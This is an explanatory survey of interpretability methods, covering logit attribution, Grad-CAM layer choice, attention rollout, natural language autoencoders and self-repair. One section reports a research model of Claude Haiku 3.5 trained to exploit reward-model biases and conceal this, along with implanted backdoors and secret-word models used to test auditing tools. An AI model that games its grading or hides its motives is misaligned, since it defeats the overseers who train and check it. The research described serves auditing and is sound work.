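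In late layers, a transcoder may largely duplicate the MLP's own neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) checked 13 public Gemma, Qwen and Llama transcoders for features whose input and output directions both closely match those of one neuron. In late layers, such features made up 58% of all feature activity in Gemma 3 1B and 83% in Gemma 3 27B. They were rare in early layers.

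Shabalin and Piotrowski also replaced the MLP's output with the contributions of its most active neurons, about 50 per token, followed by a trained linear correction. This preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the MLP output less accurately. Reconstruction accuracy is therefore an imperfect measure of whether a dictionary has captured what the model uses.

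These results qualify the usual advice against labelling single neurons. At their highest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but at lower activations they responded to more mixed inputs. In a test of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature responded to the right phrase 76% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. So a display can reasonably show strongly active neurons in late layers, but a transcoder is better for early layers or very specific labels.

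### When one component removes what another wrote

Direct logit attribution measures each component's output as if it stayed in the residual stream until the end. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a case in which most of it does not. They studied GELU-4L, a small model with four layers, and measured how much of a head's output b was still present in the residual stream h at later points:

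projection ratio = (h · b) / ‖b‖²

For one head in the first layer, the ratio rose to about 1 when the head wrote its output and stayed there through the next layer. The third layer's attention heads then reduced it to 0.12. Six of these eight heads wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed about 91% of the early head's output. When the researchers stopped them from reading that output, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the heads were responding to it.

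When a later component erases what an earlier one wrote, the result is two large contributions that mean little separately. If one head adds 3 to a word's score and a later head subtracts 3, a display of contributions shows a large positive value and a large negative one, although together the two heads have no direct effect on the output.

The researchers built four prompts to show how this can mislead. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continued with "bottom". Direct logit attribution credited the early head with favouring "bottom" over "top". But this credit hardly changed when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, so the head could not have been responding to the cupboard. The same replacement greatly changed the credit given to four other heads, as expected if they were using the prompt.

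This example is one head in one very small model, so it does not show how often erasure distorts attribution elsewhere. Oskin's measurements suggest that cancellation in general is very common. Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted word were typically seven times as large as the net contribution in its favour. In the 12-layer model, it took 53 components to reach 90% of the net score, but 23,971 to reach 90% of the sum of absolute contributions. A display that ranks components by absolute size will therefore mostly show contributions that cancel out.

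Oskin also finds that signed attribution remains informative on average. The share of the score credited to a component correlated at 0.60 with the damage from deleting it. Removing the top-ranked components often changed the prediction, whereas removing the same number at random rarely did. But the predicted word's logit fell by only 42% to 50% of the amount the attributions implied, because the remaining components partly compensated.

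Direct attribution also favours late layers, whose outputs go almost straight to the unembedding matrix. It gives no credit to a component that works only by changing what later components do. In Oskin's model, the later half of the layers received about twice as much credit as the earlier half. But removing the top 16 components from the later half changed 32% of predictions, and removing the top 16 from the earlier half changed 29%.

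One remedy, used in *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), is to divide each component's credit among the earlier components that supplied its input, and to repeat this back to the embeddings. In principle, an erasing head's negative credit would then pass to the head whose output it removed and largely cancel that head's own credit. Janiak and colleagues recommend checking attributions on prompts with different correct answers and adding activation patching, which also measures a component's effects through later layers.

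## Heatmaps for image networks and the choice of layer

Designers usually take an image classifier's heatmap from the last convolutional layer, where the class is easiest to read but the grid is coarsest.

A convolutional layer stores its activations as a stack of grids, called channels. Each channel responds to some kind of pattern, such as an edge or an ear, and each cell of its grid corresponds to a region of the picture. The grids are smaller in deeper layers, so the display must stretch them to the size of the picture. This assumes that a cell still describes the region underneath it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls that "a huge leap of trust", but adds that convolutional networks preserve enough local information to make it roughly true.

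### Grad-CAM and the last convolutional layer

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced the method on which most later heatmaps of this kind build. Let y_c be the score of class c before the softmax, and A_k(i, j) the activation of channel k at cell (i, j). Each channel gets one weight, and the heatmap is a weighted sum of the channels with negative values set to zero:

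weight_k = (1/Z) × Σ_(i,j) ∂y_c / ∂A_k(i, j)

heatmap(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k weight_k × A_k(i, j))

Z is the number of cells in the grid. The derivative measures how much the class score would change if the activation at that cell rose slightly, and the weight is the average of this derivative over the grid. Cells with negative values often belong to other objects. Keeping them raised the error rate for locating the main object in ImageNet photographs from 59.7% to 75.0%.

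The Grad-CAM formula works at any convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last one because later layers respond to meaningful parts of objects, while the fully connected layers that follow in many networks discard location. In a 200-layer network, Grad-CAM located the cat and the dog in a picture when it used the last group of layers, but failed with earlier groups. Ten years later, the last convolutional layer is still the usual choice, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) and *Combi-CAM* (2026).

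### Resolution against class information

ResNet-50, a widely used image network, processes a picture in four stages, each with a coarser grid than the one before. In *Relevance-CAM*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) tested heatmaps from the second and fourth stages on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They kept only the half of each picture that the heatmap ranked highest and measured the average percentage by which the class probability fell. A small drop means that the heatmap highlighted the parts of the picture the network needed.

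| Stage | Grid for a 224-pixel picture | Pixels per cell | Drop with Grad-CAM | Drop with Relevance-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 × 56 | 4 × 4 | Not reported | Not reported |
| 2 | 28 × 28 | 8 × 8 | 74.9% | 39.0% |
| 3 | 14 × 14 | 16 × 16 | Not reported | Not reported |
| 4 | 7 × 7 | 32 × 32 | 23.1% | 21.5% |

With Grad-CAM, moving from stage 4 to stage 2 gives 16 times as many cells but more than triples the drop. This is consistent with the results from Alain and Bengio's probes, described in the first section, which could hardly identify the object's category after the first block of ResNet-50. Even the 32-pixel cells of stage 4 overstate the precision of a late heatmap, because each cell also uses information from well outside its own square.

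### Why Grad-CAM degrades in early layers

In *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*, Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023) attribute the problem to the use of a single weight per channel. A channel in an early layer responds to a simple pattern wherever it occurs, whether on the target object or elsewhere. Suppose a channel for stripes has an activation of 2 on both a tabby cat and a striped cushion, and the derivative of the "cat" score is 3 at the cat's cell and −1 at the cushion's. If the grid has only these two cells, Grad-CAM averages the derivatives to get a weight of 1, then multiplies each activation by that weight, giving both cells a value of 2.

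Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, avoid this by weighting each position separately:

heatmap(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k max(0, ∂y_c / ∂A_k(i, j)) × A_k(i, j))

In the example, the cat's cell gets 3 × 2 = 6 and the cushion's gets 0. Jiang and colleagues use the method to collect rough locations from late layers and fine detail from early ones, then merge the two into one map.

Qiu and colleagues compared the methods on VGG-16, an older image network, again keeping half of each picture and measuring the drop:

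| Grid | Grad-CAM | LayerCAM | FG-Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 × 14 | 44.5% | 24.3% | 18.7% |
| 28 × 28 | 72.9% | 27.3% | 19.6% |
| 56 × 56 | 83.8% | 30.8% | 19.7% |

FG-Grad-CAM, their own method, computes importance at the last convolutional layer, then repeatedly divides each cell's importance among the cells of the previous layer that contributed to it. The resulting heatmap is sharp at any depth, but its class information comes from the end of the network. At an early layer, it therefore shows which activations contributed to the later evidence, not whether that layer had recognised the object.

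Lee and colleagues instead attribute Grad-CAM's failure to derivatives becoming noisy as they pass back through many layers. Relevance-CAM replaces the derivatives with relevance scores, computed by dividing the class score among the activations of each earlier layer in turn. It still uses one weight per channel, but its drop at stage 2 of ResNet-50 was roughly half of Grad-CAM's, so the single weight can't be the whole problem there. In VGG-16, however, its drop on the 28 × 28 grid was 72%, not much better than Grad-CAM's 85%.

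Lee and colleagues conclude from the ResNet result that shallow layers can extract class-specific features. A weaker reading also fits the evidence. A channel that responds to orange could pick out a goldfish against blue water without being specific to goldfish, if the later layers supply the right weight for it.

All these figures depend on the test. Lee and colleagues report a drop of 85% for Grad-CAM on VGG-16, while Qiu and colleagues report 73% at the same layer, so figures can be safely compared only within one paper. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) also compared several measures on artificial images where they knew the right answer, and found that average drop was the worst at identifying good heatmaps. Their version of average drop lets a heatmap score well by revealing most of the picture, which can be prevented by keeping exactly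 half of it.

### Small objects and combined layers

Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, propose a way to decide from the size of the object whether the last layer is enough. An object that covers a share ρ of the picture occupies about

cells = ρ × grid height × grid width

Stretching a grid over the picture puts the brightest point at the centre of a cell. An object narrower than a cell can lie between two centres, where no weighting can put the brightest point. An object two cells wide and two high always contains a centre, so the researchers recommend adding a finer layer when the object occupies fewer than about four cells. In ResNet-50, four cells cover 8% of the picture at stage 4, 2% at stage 3 and 0.5% at stage 2.

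The researchers tested the rule on brain scans and ordinary photographs, using a method that weights positions separately. Pituitary tumours covered 1.4% of the scan on average, or 0.9 cells of the last layer's 8 × 8 grid. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the tumour in only 1.3% of these scans. With the researchers' own method, it did so in 7.3% of scans using the last layer alone and in 27.7% after they added a 30 × 30 layer. In the photographs, the benefit of adding a finer layer was 21 percentage points for objects covering less than 5% of the picture and 1 point for those covering more than a third. For objects larger than about four cells, the finer layer also reduced the share of the heat that fell on the object.

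The number of cells limits a heatmap's precision but does not predict how accurately it will locate a tumour. Two other kinds of tumour, gliomas and meningiomas, occupied similar numbers of cells (2.5 and 3.0), but the combined heatmap's brightest point fell inside the tumour in 24% of glioma scans and 75% of meningioma scans. The researchers suggest that the classifier may identify gliomas partly by changes in the surrounding tissue. If so, a heatmap that correctly highlighted those changes would score lower.

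Researchers disagree about whether combining layers helps plain Grad-CAM. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues added a finer layer to a closely related method that uses one weight per channel, and most scores fell. *Winsor-CAM* (2025) combines Grad-CAM heatmaps from every convolutional layer after limiting extreme values, and reports 46.8% overlap with the labelled objects, against 39.0% for ordinary Grad-CAM. The two studies used different networks, and limiting extreme values may also have contributed to the different results.

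Domeniconi and colleagues multiply an early heatmap by the heatmaps of deeper layers, so a region stays bright only if it is bright in all of them. This removes much of the noise but can't restore anything that a deeper heatmap missed. With Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, the multiplication raised their quality score from 0.37 to 0.51 on ResNet-18 and lowered it from 0.15 to 0.07 on Swin-Tiny, a transformer.

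### Randomizing the layers one after another

A heatmap that outlines the cat in a photo can look convincing without explaining the classifier's decision, since an edge detector would outline the cat too. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test that replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and moving back layer by layer, and compares each new heatmap with the original. If the heatmap hardly changes, it can't be explaining anything that depends on the randomized weights.

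Guided Grad-CAM sharpens a Grad-CAM heatmap by multiplying it by a pixel-level map. Its output stayed almost the same whichever layer the researchers randomized, so its fine detail is weak evidence of what the network has learned.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran the test on 60 brain scans, using heatmaps from the last convolutional layer. A rank correlation of 1 means that the order of the cells did not change:

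| Randomized part | Grad-CAM | LayerCAM | Eigen-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.33 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Classifier and layers back to the middle | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Eigen-CAM shows the main pattern in a layer's activations without using the class score, so randomizing the classifier can't affect it. LayerCAM uses the class score but discards negative derivatives. Its correlation is probably high because adding up the positively weighted channels produces much the same picture whichever channels they are.

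The researchers conclude that image structure largely determines both heatmaps, whatever the model has learned. But both heatmaps changed a good deal once the test reached the middle layers, as the second row of the table shows. This suggests that they depend on features the network learned, but hardly on how the classifier uses those features to choose an answer. A display could reasonably use such a heatmap to show which parts of an image the network responds to most, but not to explain why it answered "glioma" instead of "meningioma". The test also doesn't show how well LayerCAM works in early layers, for which Jiang and colleagues designed it.

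*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that whether a method passes a sanity check depends on the images and the task. When images contained several objects but only one determined the label, even the pixel-level method behind Guided Grad-CAM passed. A designer should therefore run the check on the kind of image the display will show.

### Attention maps and rollout in vision transformers

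A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and treats each one as a token. Many designs keep the same grid at every layer, for example 14 × 14 patches for a 224 × 224-pixel image, so early layers have no finer resolution than late ones. But attention moves information between patches, so a late layer's vector for one patch may describe something elsewhere in the image.

The simplest display shows how much attention an extra token, from which the model reads its answer, pays to each patch in one layer. Attention rollout, which *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced for language models, tries to trace that attention back to the original patches. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) gives the version for images. It averages the attention weights of each layer's heads into a matrix A_l, adds the identity matrix I for what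 stays in the residual stream, and multiplies the results:

Â_l = 0.5 × A_l + 0.5 × I

rollout = Â_L × … × Â_2 × Â_1

Suppose that, in the first layer of a two-layer model, patch 2 attends only to patch 1 and the answer token attends only to itself. In the second layer, the answer token attends only to patch 2. A display of the second layer's attention highlights only patch 2. Rollout assigns 0.5 to the answer token and 0.25 each to patches 1 and 2, because half of what patch 2 passed on came from patch 1.

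*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) stresses that rollout only approximates how information moves. It leaves out the MLPs and the content that each head transfers, and its fixed 0.5 gives attention and the existing residual stream equal weight in every layer. It also doesn't depend on the class, so a picture of a cat and a dog gets the same rollout map whether the display is meant to explain "cat" or "dog", whereas Grad-CAM would give a different heatmap for each.

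Attention maps from late layers can contain bright spots on plain background. In 2024, Darcet and colleagues traced these artefacts to a few tokens with unusually long vectors. According to *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), which re-examines that work, they claimed that large models reuse patches with redundant content, such as empty background, for internal computation, and that those patches then hold little information about their own region and more about the whole picture. A bright patch of sky may therefore mean that the model stored something there, not that the sky affected the answer. *Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025) reports that the long vectors first appear between layers 15 and 40, so a map from an earlier layer should be free of the artefacts. Rollout multiplies the attention maps from all layers together, so its result can contain them too.

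Darcet and colleagues retrained the model with extra empty tokens, called registers, for this computation. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) instead edits the activations of the neurons that create the long vectors, which requires no retraining.

### Where the most useful visual features lie

For uses other than explaining a class, an earlier layer is often a better source than the last one. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports that a model trained to match pictures and videos with text had its best general-purpose features in intermediate layers. These features worked for tasks as different as answering questions about documents and estimating depth, but the model needed further training to bring them to the output. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* cites similar results for models that learned by colouring pictures or by predicting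 the next piece of an image or video.

*Improving Visual Reasoning with Iterative Evidence Refinement* (2026) shows how the choice of layer affects a heatmap. For an important token in the output of a model that handles images and text, it highlights the image patches whose vectors are most similar to the token's. With early layers, the highlights were noisy and often missed the object. In late layers, the vectors were biased toward the next output, much as they are in language models. The middle layers located the relevant regions best.

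The best layer varies between models. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) compared how well different layers worked for finding the right page among scanned documents. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model did best at layer 28 of 36, or 78% depth. The choice hardly mattered in a 2-billion-parameter version, where scores from layer 4 to layer 28 were within 0.8 points of one another. A third model, jina-embeddings-v4, did best at its final layer and scored more than 2.5 points lower at every intermediate layer tested.

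## How the layer changes written explanations and feature labels

A written description of an activation comes from one layer, but it can read like a finding about the whole model. Researchers at Anthropic described activations at two depths in the same model, and the two sets supported different conclusions about why the model misbehaved.

### One model read at two depths

The method is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, apply to several Claude models. The first of its two language models, the describer, receives the activation in place of one word of its prompt, and the second rebuilds the activation from the resulting description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, which the researchers report as the fraction of variance explained:

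FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the real activation, ĥ is the reconstructed one and h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The paper's main autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8. The score does not measure whether the text is true.

The model in the two-depth comparison was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its makers first trained it on invented documents about reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The documents described a fictitious Oxford study of 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide this. An investigator could notice the chocolate by reading the model's answers, but would find it much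 harder to discover what connected it to the model's other odd habits.

Descriptions from a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models and their biases, and sometimes the Oxford study itself, even on general prompts such as "What is your hidden goal?" Descriptions from a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but did not mention reward models. Someone who had only the later descriptions could reasonably conclude that the model had a collection of strange preferences and miss their common cause, which was that the model was exploiting what it took to be errors in its own grading.

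The missing information also proved most useful in an automated investigation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an AI agent the descriptions from the earlier layer, and it could find the cause of the model's behaviour without access to the training data. The descriptions did not significantly increase the number of individual biases the agent found.

A sparse autoencoder trained at the earlier layer showed features for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general. These features gave much the same information as the written descriptions from the later layer, so choosing the earlier layer was not enough by itself to reveal the general concept.

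The comparison doesn't show that the middle of a network is generally the best place to look for motives. The researchers chose the earlier layer because Lindsey and colleagues had found a feature for reward-model bias there. The describer also began as a copy of the altered model, so it had some knowledge of the invented documents and might have supplied the phrase "reward model" itself. But if both describers began from the same weights, this wouldn't easily explain the difference between layers. Lindsey and colleagues did not find the feature at later layers, which is a further reason to think that the model itself represents the motive differently there.

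### Secret words and injected concepts

Each of those two layers had its own describer, so the describers could have differed in quality. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a single describer, which avoids this problem. They trained it on layer 24 of the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, at 67% depth, and then gave it activations from other layers as well.

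One test used copies of Qwen3-8B that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. For six of the words ("snow", "ship", "moon", "jump", "smile" and "flag"), the describer revealed the secret more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24. In another test, Bazzani and Mossing added a vector for a known concept to the residual stream at layer 12. The describer named the concept more reliably from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24.

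The describer did worse on the layer it was trained to read, where it should be at its best, so unfamiliarity cannot explain the result. More likely, the secret word and the injected concept were less prominent by layer 24, or the model had turned them into something else. But the six words are the cases where the early layers did better, and an injected concept is naturally strong at the layer where it enters. The tests show that a describer can miss particular content at a later layer, but they do not show that early layers are better in general.

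*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) tests descriptions of Qwen3-4B activations from layers 3, 9, 15, 21, 27 and 33, which span 8% to 92% of the model's depth. Descriptions from the middle and late layers overlapped slightly more with the reference text, and layer 27, at 75% depth, did best. This does not contradict the results on secret words, because an average over many descriptions can favour a late layer even if an early one is better for a particular secret word.

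Bazzani and Mossing also built a describer that receives 28 layers at once, from layer 8 to layer 35. It revealed the six secret words and the injected concepts more often than the original describer, and did about as well or better on their other tests.

### Implanted behaviours in a 16-layer model

Even with the same describer, the best layer can depend on the behaviour an investigator is looking for. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) implanted three harmless behaviours in small language models. Some models treated false facts about baking cakes as true, some favoured Italian food, and some brought up submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. For each behaviour, the researchers produced up to seven versions using different training methods, and matched the versions on how often the behaviour appeared.

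Their layer comparison uses OLMo2-1B, an open model with 16 layers numbered from zero, so layer 7 is at 50% depth, layer 14 is at 94%, and layer 15 is the last. At each layer, they subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and examined the difference in several ways.

Activation-to-text models answered general questions about the differences at layers 7 and 14, and another language model used the answers to guess the behaviour. Both layers worked well. One often worked much better than the other, but neither was consistently better.

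The logit lens usually did much better near the output. The researchers added up the probabilities of the behaviour-related words among the lens's top 100. This total was highest at the last layer in all five submarine models in the comparison. In one of them it rose from 0.04% at layer 7 to 0.3% at layer 14 and 69% at layer 15, so a display of layer 14 would have missed nearly all of the signal visible at the next layer.

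For Italian food, by contrast, the total was highest at layer 7 in six of the seven models, reaching 2.4% in one. However, the researchers consider the layer 7 results for this behaviour to be no higher than the noise, which they estimated by having each behaviour's judge score models with a different behaviour. The figures therefore give little reason to prefer layer 7 for reading words, but they do not support a general preference for late layers either.

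The choice of layer made a clearer difference with steering. The researchers added the activation difference back to the altered model at one layer while it responded to unrelated requests, such as "Tell me a story." A second language model, which did not know the behaviour, tried to guess it from the responses. Steering worked considerably better at the middle layer than at the last two for Italian food, but the late layers worked better for submarines.

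The paper does not explain this reversal. The submarine behaviour may amount to raising the probability of a few words, which a change near the output can do directly. A preference for Italian food has to lead to mentions of different dishes in different contexts, so it may need the layers after the midpoint to determine which dish is mentioned. The logit lens results for submarines fit this account, but testing it would require more than two behaviours.

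Szablewski and colleagues report their main scores from the best layer for each model. This is a fair way to compare training methods, but an investigator who doesn't know the behaviour cannot find the best layer by checking which one reveals it. A tool fixed at one layer would have scored lower on some of these models. The behaviours are also benign and the models very small, so the best depths may differ in large models with more complicated motives.

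### Feature labels at five depths

Researchers can test feature labels on new text. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, trained a model to turn sparse autoencoder features into labels and tested it at five depths of Gemma-2-9B. They used three scores:

- Generative accuracy measures how reliably another model can use the label to write text that activates the feature.
- The input score measures how well the label describes the text that activates the feature.
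- The output score measures how well the label describes what the feature does to the model's predictions.

All three were highest at 30% depth and dipped at 50%. The input score recovered and stayed above 80% from 70% to 90% depth, while the output score kept falling and was lowest at 90% depth.

He and colleagues suggest that features in the middle are inherently harder to put into words. The curve cannot establish this, since each depth has a different sparse autoencoder and a poor set of features would also produce a dip. Their comparison of labelling methods is better evidence that some layers are hard to label. They tested five sources of labels, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, at two layers of Gemma-2-27B. Generative accuracy ranged from 30% to 54% at one layer and from 10% to 27% at the other, so the best source at the second layer did worse than the worst source at the first.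 All five sources dropped, so the cause could not be a weakness in one labelling model. The features at the second layer must have been harder to describe, either inherently or because of the sparse autoencoder that found them.

The output score falls in late layers, even though those features are closest to the predictions they affect. This may be partly because of how He and colleagues trained their labelling model. The model first learned from Neuronpedia's existing labels, which summarise text that activates a feature, and was then rewarded for labels that led to strong activation. Neither stage trained it to describe the feature's effect on predictions.

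This can do harm when a feature's trigger and effect are quite different, as in the attention feature from GPT-2 that is active on "black" and raises the score of "board". A label that mentions only "black" could do well on input and poorly on output. Such differences would produce the pattern in Gemma if they are more common near the output, although the paper does not test this. A display of late features could show the label alongside the words whose scores the feature raises, so readers do not have to infer the effect from the trigger.

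### Absent, hard to describe or made up

Descriptions from two layers can disagree for three reasons. One layer may not hold the content in a form the model can readily use. The describer may be unable to express what one of the layers contains. Or one of the descriptions may be false.

Bazzani and Mossing found probable examples of the first two. They asked whether a misleading mark had caused Qwen3-8B to answer a multiple-choice question wrongly. Neither longer training nor any of their changes to the describer helped much, and they suspect that the activations contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark. On questions about mathematical reasoning and the historical period of a text, the descriptions improved early in training and then got worse. The information must have been in the activations, because an earlier version of the describer had reported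 more of it. The researchers suggest that training gradually replaced it with details more useful for rebuilding the activation.

A describer may also be unable to express some content. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention models with an implanted backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes their behaviour. Such a model may be unable to describe its trigger even though other methods can detect it. The researchers don't know how often this problem affects natural language autoencoders.

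Written descriptions of activations often include invented content. When Claude Opus 4.6 read a text about Korean historical records, a description of one of its activations named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than names, quotations and other details, and that claims were more often true when they recurred at several token positions. These checks test claims about the input text, so they are less direct evidence about whether claims about the model's motives are true.

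Researchers disagree about whether training makes the problem worse. In the Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) reports that the usual training method increasingly added unsupported details, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour. The studies used different models and ways of judging the text, so both results could be right.

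Accurate rebuilding does not show which layer's descriptions are more truthful. In an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, the Alignment Forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* started a describer from deliberately implausible statements. After training, 99.3% of its statements were implausible, yet they allowed nearly the same rebuilding accuracy as a normal describer's. The model that did the rebuilding had apparently learned to use false statements as a code.

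A describer can also write something true that reveals little about the layer. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses the objection that the describer may just reconstruct the text the model is reading. The paper's tests with secret words partly address this. On twelve models that hinted at "moon", "ship" or "snow" but never said the word, descriptions stated it at 14% to 27% of positions. Copying the text could not have produced the word, but a capable describer might still have guessed it from the hints, even if the layer did not represent it.

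Separate experiments can test for each cause:

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The layer lacks the content | Train a probe for the content at several layers | The probe fails at this layer and succeeds at another |
| The describer is weak at this depth | Give it activations from text that openly discusses the content | It still leaves the content out |
| The description is made up | Give it activations from a prompt or model without the content | It still mentions the content |

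Researchers could train a probe on the altered Haiku model to distinguish answers that exploit some of the 47 biases from similar-looking ordinary answers, then test it on the remaining biases. If the probe worked at the layer two-thirds of the way through the model, that layer would probably represent something the biases have in common, and the describer would have missed it. Failure would be weaker evidence that the layer lacks this information, because a simple probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

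To check the later describer, researchers could have the model read an article about the biases of reward models. If the description mentioned reward models, the lack of such mentions on other prompts would be more informative. To check whether the earlier describer invents content, they could give it activations from the original Haiku model, which was not trained on the documents. Any mention of reward-model bias on an omelette recipe would then have to come from the describer.

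The same control can reveal false detections that depend on depth. When Szablewski and colleagues looked for the submarine behaviour in models that had only the Italian-food behaviour, they put the upper limit on false detections at 6.4% for layer 7 and zero for layer 14. Nearly all of them came from one prompt about a dystopian future with intelligent machines. For feature labels, the equivalent test is to write new text from the label. GPT-5 had labelled one feature in Llama-3.1-8B as third-person verbs ending in "-s", but He and colleagues found that a sentence full of such verbs did not activate it, while film titles containing the word "Hates" did.

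None of these tests shows whether the model uses the described content at the layer the description was drawn from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by editing descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the line break before the second line mentioned that plan. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and the related words to match, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When they added it strongly enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the change succeeded only about half the time, and the researchers suggest the plan may have more influence at a different layer.

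Replacing the whole activation with the rebuilt one had no effect on the rhyme in Opus 4.6. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when the researchers used the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The two tests used different models as well as different layers, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of depth. Repeating the replacement at several layers of Opus 4.6, with a describer for each layer, would show where the plan affects the rhyme most.

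## What a view of one layer misses

A single-layer view can describe its layer correctly and still mislead readers about how the model reached its answer. Models compute many answers over a range of layers, and some of the information they use never appears at the layer and token position that the display samples.

### An answer built from small contributions

Suppose a six-layer model has to choose between "Rome" and "Paris". The embedding gives "Paris" a score of 3.5 and "Rome" a score of 0. Each layer then adds one unit to the score of "Rome" and leaves "Paris" alone. Ignoring normalization, the probabilities develop like this:

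| After layer | Score of "Rome" | Score of "Paris" | Probability of "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0 | 3.5 | 2.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 7.6% |
| 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 18.2% |
| 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 37.8% |
| 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 62.2% |
| 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 81.8% |
| 6 | 6 | 3.5 | 92.4% |

Direct logit attribution would credit each layer with 1 unit, which looks minor next to the 3.5 units that the embedding gives to "Paris". Removing any one layer lowers the probability of "Rome" to 81.8%, so the model still answers "Rome". Neither test identifies an important layer, but the six layers together determine the answer, and removing any three makes the model answer "Paris".

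A reader of the residual stream would probably make a different mistake and conclude that layer 4 is special. The top word changes at that layer, and the probability of "Rome" also rises most there, by 24 percentage points. But layer 4 does the same thing as the other layers. The probability rises most at layer 4 because the top two scores are nearly equal, which is when softmax is most sensitive. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal define the "decision layer" as the one where an answer's rank improves most, which would be layer 4 here.

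Real models also combine different kinds of contributions. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in *Circuit Tracing*. The model estimates the sum along one path, computes its last digit along another, and combines the two. They found almost no features that represented the full answer before the very last layers, so a middle-layer display could show "about 92" or "ends in 5" without showing 95.

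When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for numbers ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same because the other path still supplied it. The exact wrong digits may not mean much. The 8 looks like the last digit of 9 + 9, but the same change to the features for 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

### Later layers compensate for a missing one

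When a layer is removed, later layers can change their outputs in response, so removing it may not show how much it normally matters. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this response in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. At the last token, they replaced one layer's attention or MLP output with outputs from other prompts, then recalculated how much every other layer contributed to the word the model had originally ranked first.

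The researchers expected the total loss to be at least as large as the layer's own contribution, since removing a layer can also disrupt the layers that depend on it. For most prompts and layers, the loss was smaller. In one example, after they replaced the attention output of layer 18, the attention part of layer 20 contributed more. Late MLPs, which often lower the score of the leading word, also lowered it less.

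These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23, the size of the attention output's direct contribution explained 92% of the variation in how much later layers compensated for its loss.

With 70% compensation, removing one layer from the six-layer example would lower the score for "Rome" by only 0.3 units instead of 1. Its probability would fall from 92.4% to 90.0%, and a researcher could easily conclude that the layer hardly matters. Early layers in the Chinchilla model showed the opposite mismatch. They contributed almost nothing directly, but replacing their outputs did a lot of damage.

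Earlier researchers suspected that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so there must be another cause. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components, which would reward redundancy.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same kind of compensation on ordinary text. It tested individual attention heads of Pythia-1B on a million tokens, focusing on the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect. The model partly made up for the loss of many heads, including some in the last layer. No attention or MLP layer comes after those last-layer heads, so the compensation must come from the final normalization, which rescales whatever remains.

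### Features that last for many layers

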